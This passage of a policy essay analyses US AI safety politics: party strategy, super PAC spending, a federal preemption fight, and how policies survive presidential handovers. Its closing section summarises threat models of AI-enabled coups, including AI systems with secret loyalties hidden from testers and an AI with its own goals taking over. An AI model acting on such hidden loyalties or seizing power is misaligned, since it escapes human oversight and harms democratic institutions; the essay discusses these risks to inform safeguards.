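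If both descriptions are right, a single small organization should choose a party while the movement as a whole works with both. Two organizations with eight units each could together meet the minimum for both parties, and neither would have to defend the other's political allies. This is close to what Leicht recommends. A candidate on the unorthodox right might listen to a donor who worries about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist might want to hear more about the risks but refuse to meet anyone with ties to an AI company.

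The movement may soon have enough money for this. Leicht expects many employees of AI developers to become very rich when their companies go public, and some will want to spend the money on politics. They disagree about many things, including whether to nationalize the laboratories and whether to keep the best models from the public. Only a few organizations could currently take their donations, and Leicht thinks those organizations have similar tactics. The drawbacks of adding new ones are that safety groups would sometimes fight in public and donors would have to give up control over tactics to experienced operatives. Leicht welcomes the fights because nobody has yet shown which safety policy is best.

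Divided government may favor a broad movement as well. According to LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, coalitions whose members had diverse interests were more influential in three recent Congresses with divided government than under unified government. Large coalitions of similar groups didn't gain in the same way, nor did coalitions that gave a lot to campaigns. But the study also suggests that stopping a bill is easier than passing one when the parties share power, so a diverse coalition may agree on little beyond what to block.

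### The fight over the Trahan-Obernolte bill

In 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, presented a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. By Leicht's account, it would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier models into a federal law and made them easier to enforce. It would also have strengthened and funded the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models. In exchange, it would have preempted, or overridden, many state laws on AI development, which the industry had wanted for years.

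Several prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has ties to the Public First network, ran ads against Trahan. Leicht reports that the ads linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and did not discuss the bill's safety provisions. One ad ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht thinks the groups had two reasons. They believed a later deal would be better, because states were passing more laws and voters were becoming more worried. They also belonged to the alliance that had defeated a ban on state AI laws in 2025. That alliance included child safety groups, labor unions and right-wing populists, most of whom would never have accepted preemption in return for rules on frontier models alone.

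Keeping an alliance together is one of the better arguments for choosing a side. If the safety groups had taken the deal, the unions and child safety groups would have had little reason to help them next time. State laws are also the main binding rules that frontier developers now face, and it is reasonable to hesitate to trade them for a federal law that a hostile administration might not enforce.

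But the side the groups chose crossed party lines. Their alliance ranged from Democratic convention-goers to people who might have worked for the right-wing site Breitbart, while the bill they opposed had a sponsor from each party. The groups could work with both parties either by bargaining with industry or by joining a populist alliance against it, and these two approaches led to opposite positions on the same bill. Safety groups therefore need more than the advice to "be bipartisan" to decide what to do.

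Leicht, who admits to liking the draft, thinks it would almost certainly have failed anyway, so opposing it probably did little direct harm. The indirect harm could be larger, because a legislator who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with the alliance about copyright or privacy may conclude that proposing something new will bring attack ads. The argument for waiting also depends on timelines. If a deal in 2028 would be 50% better than one in 2027, waiting is worthwhile only if the later deal is at least two-thirds as likely to become law in time. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, a rule governing AI that builds AI might come too late to matter.

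### Did early AI governance work lean too far toward Democrats?

People who worked on AI policy under Biden disagree about whether they caused some of the Republican hostility that followed. In a 2025 forum discussion, one participant argued that advocates had taken technical proposals to the administration in office, as anyone would. The administration adopted some of them, and the participant thought this alone created lasting Republican opposition to a subject that had been fairly neutral.

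An advocate who had lobbied both parties thought Republican opposition was shallow. Republican staff did not object to reducing catastrophic risks, but they disliked regulation in general, wanted to reject anything Biden had done and were waiting to see what Trump's position would be. The advocate argued that safety groups should have endorsed only bills with sponsors from both parties. Biden's executive order on AI could not meet that standard because executive orders have no sponsors. The advocate also thought the order achieved too little to be worth the resentment it caused, since a company could have reported that its model was dangerous and released it anyway.

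The other participant replied that few people had expected Congress to act, so an executive order looked attractive to anyone who thought time was short. Reporting requirements might still have helped, because a company that has to report a problem has a reason to fix it.

Events in 2026 mostly support the view that the opposition was shallow. Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day back, but 16 months later he signed one that gave the government early access to frontier models. That would have been much harder if Republicans had come to treat oversight as a matter of party identity. But the administration changed its mind only because of Mythos's hacking ability, so oversight's earlier association with Biden may have delayed it by a year or more.

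Asking for sponsors from both parties is sensible for a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate, but it doesn't guarantee a bill that safety groups will support. The Trahan-Obernolte draft had sponsors from both parties, and safety groups attacked it. The rule also lets either party veto what advocates may support, which is a serious drawback when a decision is urgent. It works better as a default than as a strict requirement. When a group makes an exception for an executive order or a one-party bill, it can limit the harm to its relations with the other party by briefing that party before endorsing the measure.

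A participant in a later discussion thought both sides of this dispute overestimated how much advocates can control. On this view, AI will become partisan by 2028 simply because more voters will care about it, and American politics sorts almost every prominent issue by party. Advocates should therefore try to keep AI from becoming prominent for as long as they can, and quietly pass what they can in the meantime. Data centers are already a prominent issue, but few voters are paying attention to technical questions such as what an auditor may inspect, so a quiet deal on those may still be possible.

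### How the super PACs hedge

The two main AI networks spent 2026 backing both parties. For the Bellingcat investigation *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns just before the midterms. Leading the Future, the network that wants light regulation, funded an ad praising Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. It also funded an ad in Texas that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior".

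Public First, which wants binding rules, also backed both parties. In Texas, its Republican arm ran an ad for Carlos De La Cruz and its Democratic arm ran one for Colin Allred. None of these four ads mentions AI.

Koltai's figures show how each network divided its money:

| Network | To its Democratic arm | To its Republican arm |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $20 million | $20 million |
| Public First | $19.4 million | $8.2 million |

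Leading the Future split its money evenly, which is the best division under the square-root model for a group that wants influence and thinks either party could win. Public First put about 70% into its Democratic arm, counting transfers from both its nonprofit and its bipartisan super PAC. That would be the best division if Democrats had a 60% chance of winning, but the group may simply have found more Democrats who agreed with it.

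Separate arms let a network appeal to each party in that party's own terms, much as Leicht recommends. But Leicht wants organizations that actually hold different views, whereas these arms share a funder and a purpose and differ mainly in what they tell voters. A Utah Democrat who liked McAdams for standing up to Trump might feel cheated to learn who had paid for the ad. McAdams would presumably have known, so the ad could still help the network get a meeting with him.

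It is hard to say how much trust this loses, but the loss probably matters more for Public First. An industry group can point to jobs and investment whether or not anyone trusts it. A safety group often has to ask legislators to believe a warning about something that has not happened yet, and it will struggle if they think the group tells each audience what it wants to hear. Ads that leave out AI also give the winner no mandate to act on it.

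### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Climate change is the cautionary example that advocates most often have in mind. In 2008, both presidential nominees, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported a national cap on greenhouse gas emissions with tradable permits. When the House passed a bill to create one in 2009, only eight Republicans voted for it, and no Republican nominee has run on the idea since. Protecting the ozone layer, by contrast, had support from both parties. Ronald Reagan's administration negotiated the 1987 treaty that limited the chemicals damaging it, and the Senate approved the treaty by 83 votes to none. In that case, scientists could measure the damage and the main manufacturers came to accept the limits. AI incidents can also be measured, but AI companies have not agreed on what to limit.

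Voters in both parties are worried about AI, though Democrats are more so. In a late-September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Similar shares of each party wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. The parties differed more on limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries.

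This suggests that arguments will work with both parties when they concern subjects on which the parties don't already differ, such as rules to keep AI under human control, rather than a data center's emissions. It also explains why Republican leaders keep bringing up China when they reject a slowdown.

In that poll, 23% of adults said the Democrats would do a better job on AI, 21% said the Republicans would and 39% said neither would. A YouGov poll taken a week earlier found that likely voters trusted Democrats more, so the result may depend on who is surveyed and whether they can answer "neither".

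Politicians have moved much faster. In February 2026, Kagan-Kans argued in *The left is missing out on AI* that the American left had refused to take AI seriously. Several of its leading magazines dismissed chatbots as machines that predict the next word, and an OpenAI researcher complained that all the interesting thinking about humanity's long-term future was happening on the right. Mills and Curi describe research for a pro-regulation nonprofit which found that, by October, 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates were mentioning technology on X nearly four times as often as in January. Only jobs and the economy came up more often in their press releases. Most of those mentions of technology concerned data centers and phone bans in schools, so the count is weak evidence of the candidates' views on losing control of AI.

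On 13 November, Tomorrow Together, one of the groups that had campaigned against the AI industry in the midterms, announced a $1.1 million project to work out how Democrats should talk about AI before 2028 (ABC News, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda ahead of 2028*, 2026). The announcement coincided with a conference of Democrats in Denver, where the data analyst David Shor said AI is a rare issue on which voters of both parties support regulation. Rob Flaherty, one of the group's founders, said AI had been a "jump ball" at the start of the election cycle and that Democrats now had the lead, thanks to Trump.

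A bipartisan law could be popular for the reason Shor gives, but Flaherty's point is a reason for Democrats not to share the credit for one, because a party that is winning an argument wants it to continue. If the Democratic nominee in 2028 runs on AI safety against a Republican who opposes it, Republican voters may well start to follow their leaders in opposing it, as they did on climate.

Republicans haven't settled on a position on AI regulation, however. DeSantis has openly broken with Trump over it, and even Vance has not ruled it out. If Republicans choose a 2028 nominee who favors rules on frontier models, the parties could compete to be tougher. If they choose one who treats such rules as a Democratic plot, backing Republicans to gain influence will achieve little for years.

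This uncertainty is an argument for working with Republicans now, while their position can still change. Fewer groups are also doing that work. Tomorrow Together and Alex Bores's nonprofit are already helping Democrats with AI, and Democratic candidates are asking for advice. If others have put nine units of effort into the Democrats and one into the Republicans, and influence grows with the square root of effort, one more unit adds 0.16 to influence with Democrats and 0.41 to influence with Republicans. The extra unit is then better used on Republicans unless Democrats have at least a 72% chance of winning. An organization with only one unit to offer may be too small for Republicans to notice, so it would probably do better to work with conservatives the party already listens to.

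## What does a change of government interrupt or undo?

An AI policy adopted in 2027 will be of limited use if it doesn't survive January 2029. A new president can cancel some policies within hours of taking office, while others take years to remove. A change of government also interrupts work in progress. Experienced officials leave, their replacements wait for Senate confirmation, and companies and foreign governments put off commitments until they know who they will be dealing with.

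### How much can a president do at each stage of a term?

Presidents often get the most from Congress in their first year. In *Transitions in Crisis*, Antholis and Marchick (2020) studied ten handovers during political or economic crises. For each of the four Democrats who took office in a recession, a Congress controlled by his own party passed significant economic laws in his first year. Barack Obama's $800 billion recovery package became law within a month because negotiations had begun before the inauguration. This advantage rarely lasts, as the president's party has lost House seats in 21 of the 23 midterms since 1938.

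A new president is short of staff during the same months. About 1,300 posts need Senate confirmation. Timothy Geithner became Treasury secretary six days after Obama's inauguration, in the middle of a financial crisis, but the Senate didn't confirm a deputy until May. The delay can be much longer for the under secretary of commerce who runs export controls, which the government used against Anthropic in June 2026. The Senate took more than 14 months after the inauguration to confirm Joe Biden's nominee, Alan Estevez, but less than two to confirm Donald Trump's, Jeffrey Kessler. In 2025 the Senate began to let a majority confirm many lower-ranking nominees in batches, which will help the next president only if their party controls the Senate.

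In the campaign year, Congress has more trouble passing new laws, and federal agency rules become easier to cancel. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can strike down a recent rule by a simple majority in each chamber, so a Senate minority can't block the vote. Congress has 60 days of session to do this, and if it adjourns before they run out, the next Congress gets a new period. In the last three presidential election years, the cutoff fell between mid-June and late August, and the next Congress could strike down rules that agencies had finished after it.

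The president still has to sign the cancellation, so the act is mainly useful after a change of party. Congress had used it successfully only once before 2017. That year it struck down 14 rules from Obama's last months, and in 2021 it struck down three from Trump's first term. Once a rule is struck down, the agency can't issue another that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a law allowing it. A rule on frontier models that an agency rushed out in October 2028 could therefore leave the next government with less power than if nobody had written it. Rules often take a year or more to write, so an agency that wants to finish by early summer 2028 should start in the first half of 2027.

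The handover between election day and the inauguration takes up only about 5% of a four-year term, but AI could change noticeably in that time. If capabilities kept doubling every four months, the rate McGuire relies on, the best models at the inauguration would be about one and a half times as capable as those on election day.

### The banking panic of 1933

Franklin Roosevelt defeated President Herbert Hoover on 8 November 1932, but under the calendar of the time he didn't take office until 4 March 1933. *The Hoover-Roosevelt Interregnum* (Andrews, 1951) describes a president voters had rejected, an outgoing Congress that refused to support him, and a successor who had no constitutional power yet.

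The worst of the panic came in the last three weeks. On 14 February, Michigan's governor closed the state's banks to save one in Detroit, and people in other states rushed to withdraw their money. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber 2009) reports that the public's holdings of cash rose by $1.78 billion, or more than 30%, between 8 February and 8 March. *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run on the Dollar?* (Wigmore 1987) found that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lost 61% of its gold reserves between 1 February and 4 March.

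Treasury and Federal Reserve officials thought President Hoover should close every bank in the country for a few days and drafted a proclamation for him, but he wouldn't act without Roosevelt's agreement. According to *The Banking Crisis*, Hoover telephoned Roosevelt twice on the night of 3 March, and Roosevelt replied that state governors were free to do what they wished. Jabaily writes in *Bank Holiday of 1933* that neither man seemed willing to take the next step and that Roosevelt's advisers were content to stay vague until he was in the White House.

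Roosevelt issued a proclamation based on the same drafts at 1 a.m. on 6 March, 36 hours after taking the oath. Hoover's Treasury secretary, Ogden Mills, and his team stayed on to help the new officials write an emergency banking law (Financial History, 2023). Congress passed it on 9 March, and banks began to reopen on 13 March. By the end of the month, people had returned two-thirds of the cash they had hoarded during the panic.

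The plan and the people who understood it were therefore available before the inauguration. One reason nobody used them is that Hoover had asked for much more than consent. In Hoover (1933), *Letter from Herbert Hoover to Franklin D. Roosevelt*, he asked for prompt public promises that the new government would not inflate the currency and would balance the budget, even if that took higher taxes. In a second letter ten days later, reproduced in Hoover, *The New Deal*, he still wanted that declaration, but he also offered to cooperate in every way and urged Roosevelt to call Congress into session soon after 4 March.

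Roosevelt couldn't honestly have made the promise about the currency. He had been discussing devaluation since December, and between April and July he cut the dollar's value by almost 60%. Wigmore argues that people who expected devaluation caused much of the run by swapping their dollars for gold while they could. If so, expectations about the next government's policy did damage before it took office. Hoover may also have been cautious because the president's authority to close the banks was in doubt; the emergency act confirmed it retroactively.

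### The financial crisis of 2008

In September 2008, George W. Bush told aides "I'm not going to be Herbert Hoover", according to the Miller Center's *The worst financial crisis since the Great Depression*. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue fund, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a month before the election.

The Center for Presidential Transition's *Collaboration in Crisis* (2020) describes how the Bush administration and Obama's team worked together. Before the election, Treasury officials had planned to start sharing information with the winner the day after the vote. Bush met Obama six days after the election, and the Sun Journal quotes his promise to tell Obama about any big decision. When the government rescued Citigroup in late November, Bush called Obama. Obama had been saying that the country had only one president at a time, but on the Monday after the rescue he presented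 his economic team and said there wasn't a minute to waste (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2008).

The center promotes smooth handovers, but its own account shows that cooperation had limits. Obama declined to attend a November summit of world leaders on the crisis, partly because his presence might have confused other governments about American policy. In late November the two teams failed to agree on a single official to oversee a rescue of the car industry.

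Bush responded to that failure by giving the carmakers more time. A member of Obama's car industry team told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that General Motors and Chrysler had no cash left. The Treasury lent them enough to keep operating and required restructuring plans by 17 February and repayment by 31 March, ten weeks after Obama took office.

The rescue fund needed a similar arrangement. By January the government had spent the first $350 billion, and Obama said in *Remarks by the President-Elect on Funds from the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2009) that it would be irresponsible to take office without money for another emergency. He asked Bush to request the other half from Congress, and Bush did so the same day. Congress had 15 days to consider the request, according to PBS (2009), so waiting until the inauguration could have left the new government without the money into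 February.

The two handovers probably went differently because Bush had clear legal authority and money, and Hoover had neither. Bush and Obama also agreed on the general approach, since Obama had voted for the fund as a senator, while Hoover and Roosevelt disagreed about the dollar. And Hoover was asking for help from the man who had just beaten him, whereas Bush hadn't been on the ballot. We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most, but Bush couldn't have lent the money without Congress's approval, however willing he and Obama were to cooperate.

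### What if a critical AI decision fell in the next handover?

Suppose on 20 November 2028 a developer tells the government that its new model can do most of the work of building the next one. Trump could restrict foreign access to the new model within a day with export controls. He would need a new law to impose a clear rule on what the company does internally, and the outgoing Congress would have only six weeks left. China would have little reason to sign an agreement that the next president might abandon, unless it expected worse terms from that president.

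Like Bush, Trump won't have been a candidate. If JD Vance wins, the two governments will share many of the same people. If a Democrat wins after campaigning against Trump's AI policy, the disagreement could be as deep as the one over the dollar in 1933. The last time Trump handed over to a Democrat, he disputed the 2020 result, and the government didn't formally release resources to Biden's team until 23 November, 20 days after the vote. A 2022 law gives both candidates access to those resources if neither concedes within five days.

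Companies' expectations could again cause harm before the winner takes office. If the winner has promised to limit training, developers will have 74 days before the inauguration to start or finish large training runs. If the winner has promised to remove controls, companies will have little reason to spend money complying with them. A candidate could weaken the incentive to rush by saying during the campaign that any limit would also cover models trained after election day, though the new government might need a law to enforce that.

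Bush's loan to the carmakers suggests that a more practical approach is to use measures that expire a few weeks after the inauguration. The 60-to-90-day waiting period that Dario Amodei proposed would work this way without anyone planning it. A 90-day wait that began at any point in the handover would end under the new president, as would a 60-day wait that began on or after 22 November. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would usually be too short.

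Waiting is the wrong choice if a model is already attacking computer systems, just as the government couldn't wait for Obama to take office before rescuing Citigroup. The outgoing president would have to act alone, and would do it better with orders already drafted. Officials could also arrange security clearances for a few advisers to each nominee in summer 2028. Nobody would have to agree on policy first, and although half of the advisers would turn out not to need their clearances, that is a minor drawback.

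The danger continues after the inauguration. The Miller Center's *Prepare for a crisis* points out that a crisis can arrive before a new president has much experience or any real relationship with Congress and foreign leaders. If an AI crisis came in March 2029, acting officials could be running the offices that handle frontier models.

### What happened to Biden's AI order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later. The order's best-known requirement was that developers report safety test results to the government. According to LawAI, the Commerce Department had begun to demand reports by 29 January 2024, so companies were under the requirement for about a year.

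Part of the work survived because Trump's administration kept the AI Safety Institute open under a new name. Loesel notes in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have given the government their models for testing since 2024, and that many other leading developers joined them in May 2026. The companies had volunteered for the testing, so revoking the order did not end it. When the administration became alarmed about hacking, it already had people who knew how to test a model.

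Presidents revoke their predecessors' orders less often than this case suggests. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) analyzed nearly 6,500 executive orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. Presidents never revoked 74% of the non-ceremonial orders. On average, an order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next presidential term, and a change of party raised that chance by about 4.5 percentage points.

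Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order, so anyone in 2024 who expected him to win should have put the chance of revocation well above the roughly 15% those figures suggest. The average includes thousands of orders that no candidate mentioned. It also counts only formal revocations, and a president can leave an order in place and ignore it. On the other hand, many revocations changed little. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, most of them obsolete.

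Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents revoked 30% of orders that only set rules for the future, compared with 21% of orders that release, move, alter or assign government property or staff. A new president can stop a reporting requirement with a signature, but can't take back documents that the government has published or easily reclaim land that it has sold.

For AI, this favors spending on things that outlast the order, such as monitoring equipment installed in data centers, published test methods and trained evaluators. But orders that fund these things usually need money from Congress, and they were 19 points less common under divided government, which begins again in January 2027. Trump's June 2026 order mostly sets procedures, so his successor could end it easily.

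### Which policies last longest?

This table ranks the main instruments from least to most durable. The ranking is a judgment, and a badly designed law can fail sooner than a well-liked order.

| Instrument | Who can end it | Time needed | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company, or a president who stops asking | None | The White House accord of September 2026 |
| Executive order | The president | A day | Biden's 2023 order |
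| Late agency rule | The agency, or Congress and the president by simple majority | Weeks or months | Biden's January 2025 chip export rule |
| Government contract | Usually the government, if it pays the costs so far | Weeks or months | The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic |
| Older agency rule | The agency, usually after public comment | Often a year or more | The 2022 limits on chip exports to China |
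| Treaty | In practice, the president | Often six months' to a year's notice | None |
| State law | The state, or Congress by overriding it | Months or years | New York's RAISE Act |
| Federal law | Congress and the president, usually with 60 senators | Often never happens | None specifically on frontier models |

Biden's chip export rule shows how easily a new government can undo a rule issued late in the previous term. The Commerce Department published it five days before Biden left office and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before that deadline, Trump's officials announced that they would withdraw the rule. They didn't need Congress to do so, and most companies had never had to follow the rule.

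Treaties rank lower than one might expect because they are much easier to leave than to make. Two-thirds of the Senate has to approve a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from several without asking the Senate. In 2019, Trump withdrew the United States from the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles after six months' notice. Research summarized by Lowande and Poznansky suggests that treaties still outlast less formal international agreements. Inspectors already working in the United States and China might protect an AI agreement between the two countries better than the Senate's vote would.

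A new president can't repeal state laws. The main threat to them is a federal deal that overrides them, which could come under any government. A federal law is formally the most durable, but a president who dislikes it can appoint people who barely enforce it. Antholis and Marchick think laws with support from both parties last longest, which is another reason to accept a weaker bill if it wins the other party's support.

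### Protecting a policy from the next government

Politicians know their opponents may inherit whatever they build. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that this explains why so many public agencies seem badly designed. A group that wins power today "does not own what it creates", in Moe's words, so it designs agencies that its opponents will find hard to control. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001) lists Moe's examples of such designs, which include writing detailed instructions into the law, hiring professionals who will defend their independence, limiting political oversight and giving the courts a larger role.

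Moe thought that protecting a policy through law works in the United States because laws there are hard to pass and therefore hard to repeal. In a parliamentary country such as Britain, a new majority can usually undo the protection along with the policy.

De Figueiredo thought Moe had overlooked how much the odds of losing vary. In his model, chance repeatedly decides which of two groups governs, and whoever governs can dismantle the other's programs or leave them alone. If one group nearly always wins, it has little to gain from restraint, because it will seldom need the favor returned. The weaker group knows this, so it protects its programs when it does govern. If the two are evenly matched, each has more to gain from a truce, so they may leave each other's programs alone. But if they can't reach a truce, both will protect their own.

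American presidential elections are close to evenly matched, so this model is mildly encouraging about AI. The parties could agree to keep a basic system for testing models whoever wins. Each would have to trust the other to keep the agreement, and Trump made that harder by revoking Biden's order as soon as he took office.

Protecting a policy from hostile officials also stops friendly ones from improving it. Suppose a rule is worth 100 points a term to the party that writes it, as long as officials keep it up to date, and there is a 50% chance that the next government will repeal it. Without protection, the rule is worth an expected 100 + 50 = 150 points over two terms. If protection makes the rule 10% less useful but guarantees that it survives, the rule is worth 90 + 90 = 180 points.

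That calculation assumes AI doesn't improve. If a rule that nobody can adjust loses half its value by the second term, the protected version is worth 90 + 45, or 135, and the party should have left it unprotected. Protection is better only if the rule keeps at least two-thirds of its value. If the risk of repeal were just 15%, the unprotected rule would be worth 185, so it would be the better choice even if AI stopped improving.

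The numbers above are invented, but a law modeled on Biden's order could have had the same problem. The order identified the models it covered mainly by the computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. If Congress had written that threshold into law, a developer with a more efficient method could have built an equally dangerous model below it, and changing the threshold would have required another law.

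As a compromise, Congress could write duties such as outside testing and incident reporting into the law and let an agency update the thresholds. The next president could then weaken the law by appointing someone who raises the thresholds. Congress could limit this by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and letting states or companies challenge them in court. It might have more trouble protecting the agency's leaders from being fired, since Trump has already fired members of several commissions that Congress meant to be independent.

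### The next president inherits the powers too

A hostile successor might use a policy for its own ends instead of abolishing it. Loesel, of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government checkpoint for AI models will "inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. A government that can delay the release of a model because it helps hackers could also delay one because it criticizes the president. Loesel cites China, where a registration system for algorithms became a way to control what chatbots may say.

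A new government can turn a power its predecessor used for AI safety to other purposes, though this isn't inevitable. Something similar has already happened in America. Biden used the Defense Production Act to collect safety test results from AI companies, and the Trump administration later threatened to use it against Anthropic. The Act dates from the Korean War, so Trump would have had this power anyway, but Biden's order had shown that a president could apply it to an AI company in peacetime.

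Anyone designing a new government power could therefore ask whether they would still want it if the candidate they most fear won in 2028. A requirement to publish safety information does much better on this test than a power to approve or refuse each model, because a publication requirement is hard to use against a single company.

The events of June 2026 count against giving presidents as little power as possible, because the administration came close to licensing models without a licensing law. A narrow law might have protected Anthropic better than no law, by specifying when the government may delay a model, for how long and who can appeal. Congress can also make a power expire unless it votes to renew it. The best expiry date would be about a year into a new term, because expiry in January 2029 could leave a new president with no authority during a crisis.

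### Could an incumbent use AI to stay in office?

All of this assumes that governments change. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, argues that this could stop being true even in established democracies. At present, rulers who want to break the law need help from many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that obey one person could replace them.

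Forethought identifies three sources of danger. A leader could openly demand AI systems that put the leader's orders ahead of the law. Someone could build systems with secret loyalties that testers can't find. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. In the report's example of a head of state who takes over gradually, without robot soldiers, the leader uses AI to plan campaigns, watch opponents and prosecute them selectively. The leader then blames a cyberattack on a foreign country and uses it as an excuse for emergency powers.

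Much of this is unlikely by November 2028. The dangers from loyal and secretly loyal systems depend on governments and armies using AI very widely, which takes longer than inventing it. A president would also find it hard to seize control of American elections, because states and thousands of local offices run them. Campaigning persuades so few voters in general elections that even a brilliant AI strategist might not win landslides. Trump can't run again, but the winner in 2028 can run for re-election in 2032, when AI will probably be much more capable and government will depend on it more.

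Exclusive access could matter sooner. The June 2026 order already allows the government a head start of up to 30 days with powerful new models. It does not authorize officials to use them against political opponents, but if such a model arrived in October 2028, very few people outside the executive branch and the company could check whether they had done so.

*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that hacking ability like Mythos's will spread to other companies and eventually to models that anyone can download. A small group outside government could then disrupt important systems at a critical moment, such as when states are counting votes. This spread would reduce an incumbent's advantage but give more people the means to interfere.

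A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power, and would have few people left to keep it under control. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take over instead. This risk might deter a leader who understood it, but a leader who went ahead without understanding it would expose everyone to a takeover by either the leader or the AI.

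The hardest objection for Forethought is that a leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could also remove the safeguards against one. Forethought replies that many leaders would take power only if an easy opportunity appeared, and that a government can't rewrite a company's terms of service by itself. But a government can still buy from another company, as the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic shows, so a company's terms will constrain a president only if most of its competitors insist on similar ones.

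Safeguards are probably harder to remove when several institutions share them. Forethought recommends that Congress build its own technical expertise, that the armed forces buy AI from more than one supplier, and that governments avoid merging AI development into a single national project unless that is needed to reduce other risks. The last recommendation conflicts with proposals to nationalize the leading developers for safety. A president who took over a laboratory in 2028 might stop a reckless race, but would also give the winner of that year's election control of the most capable AI in the world.
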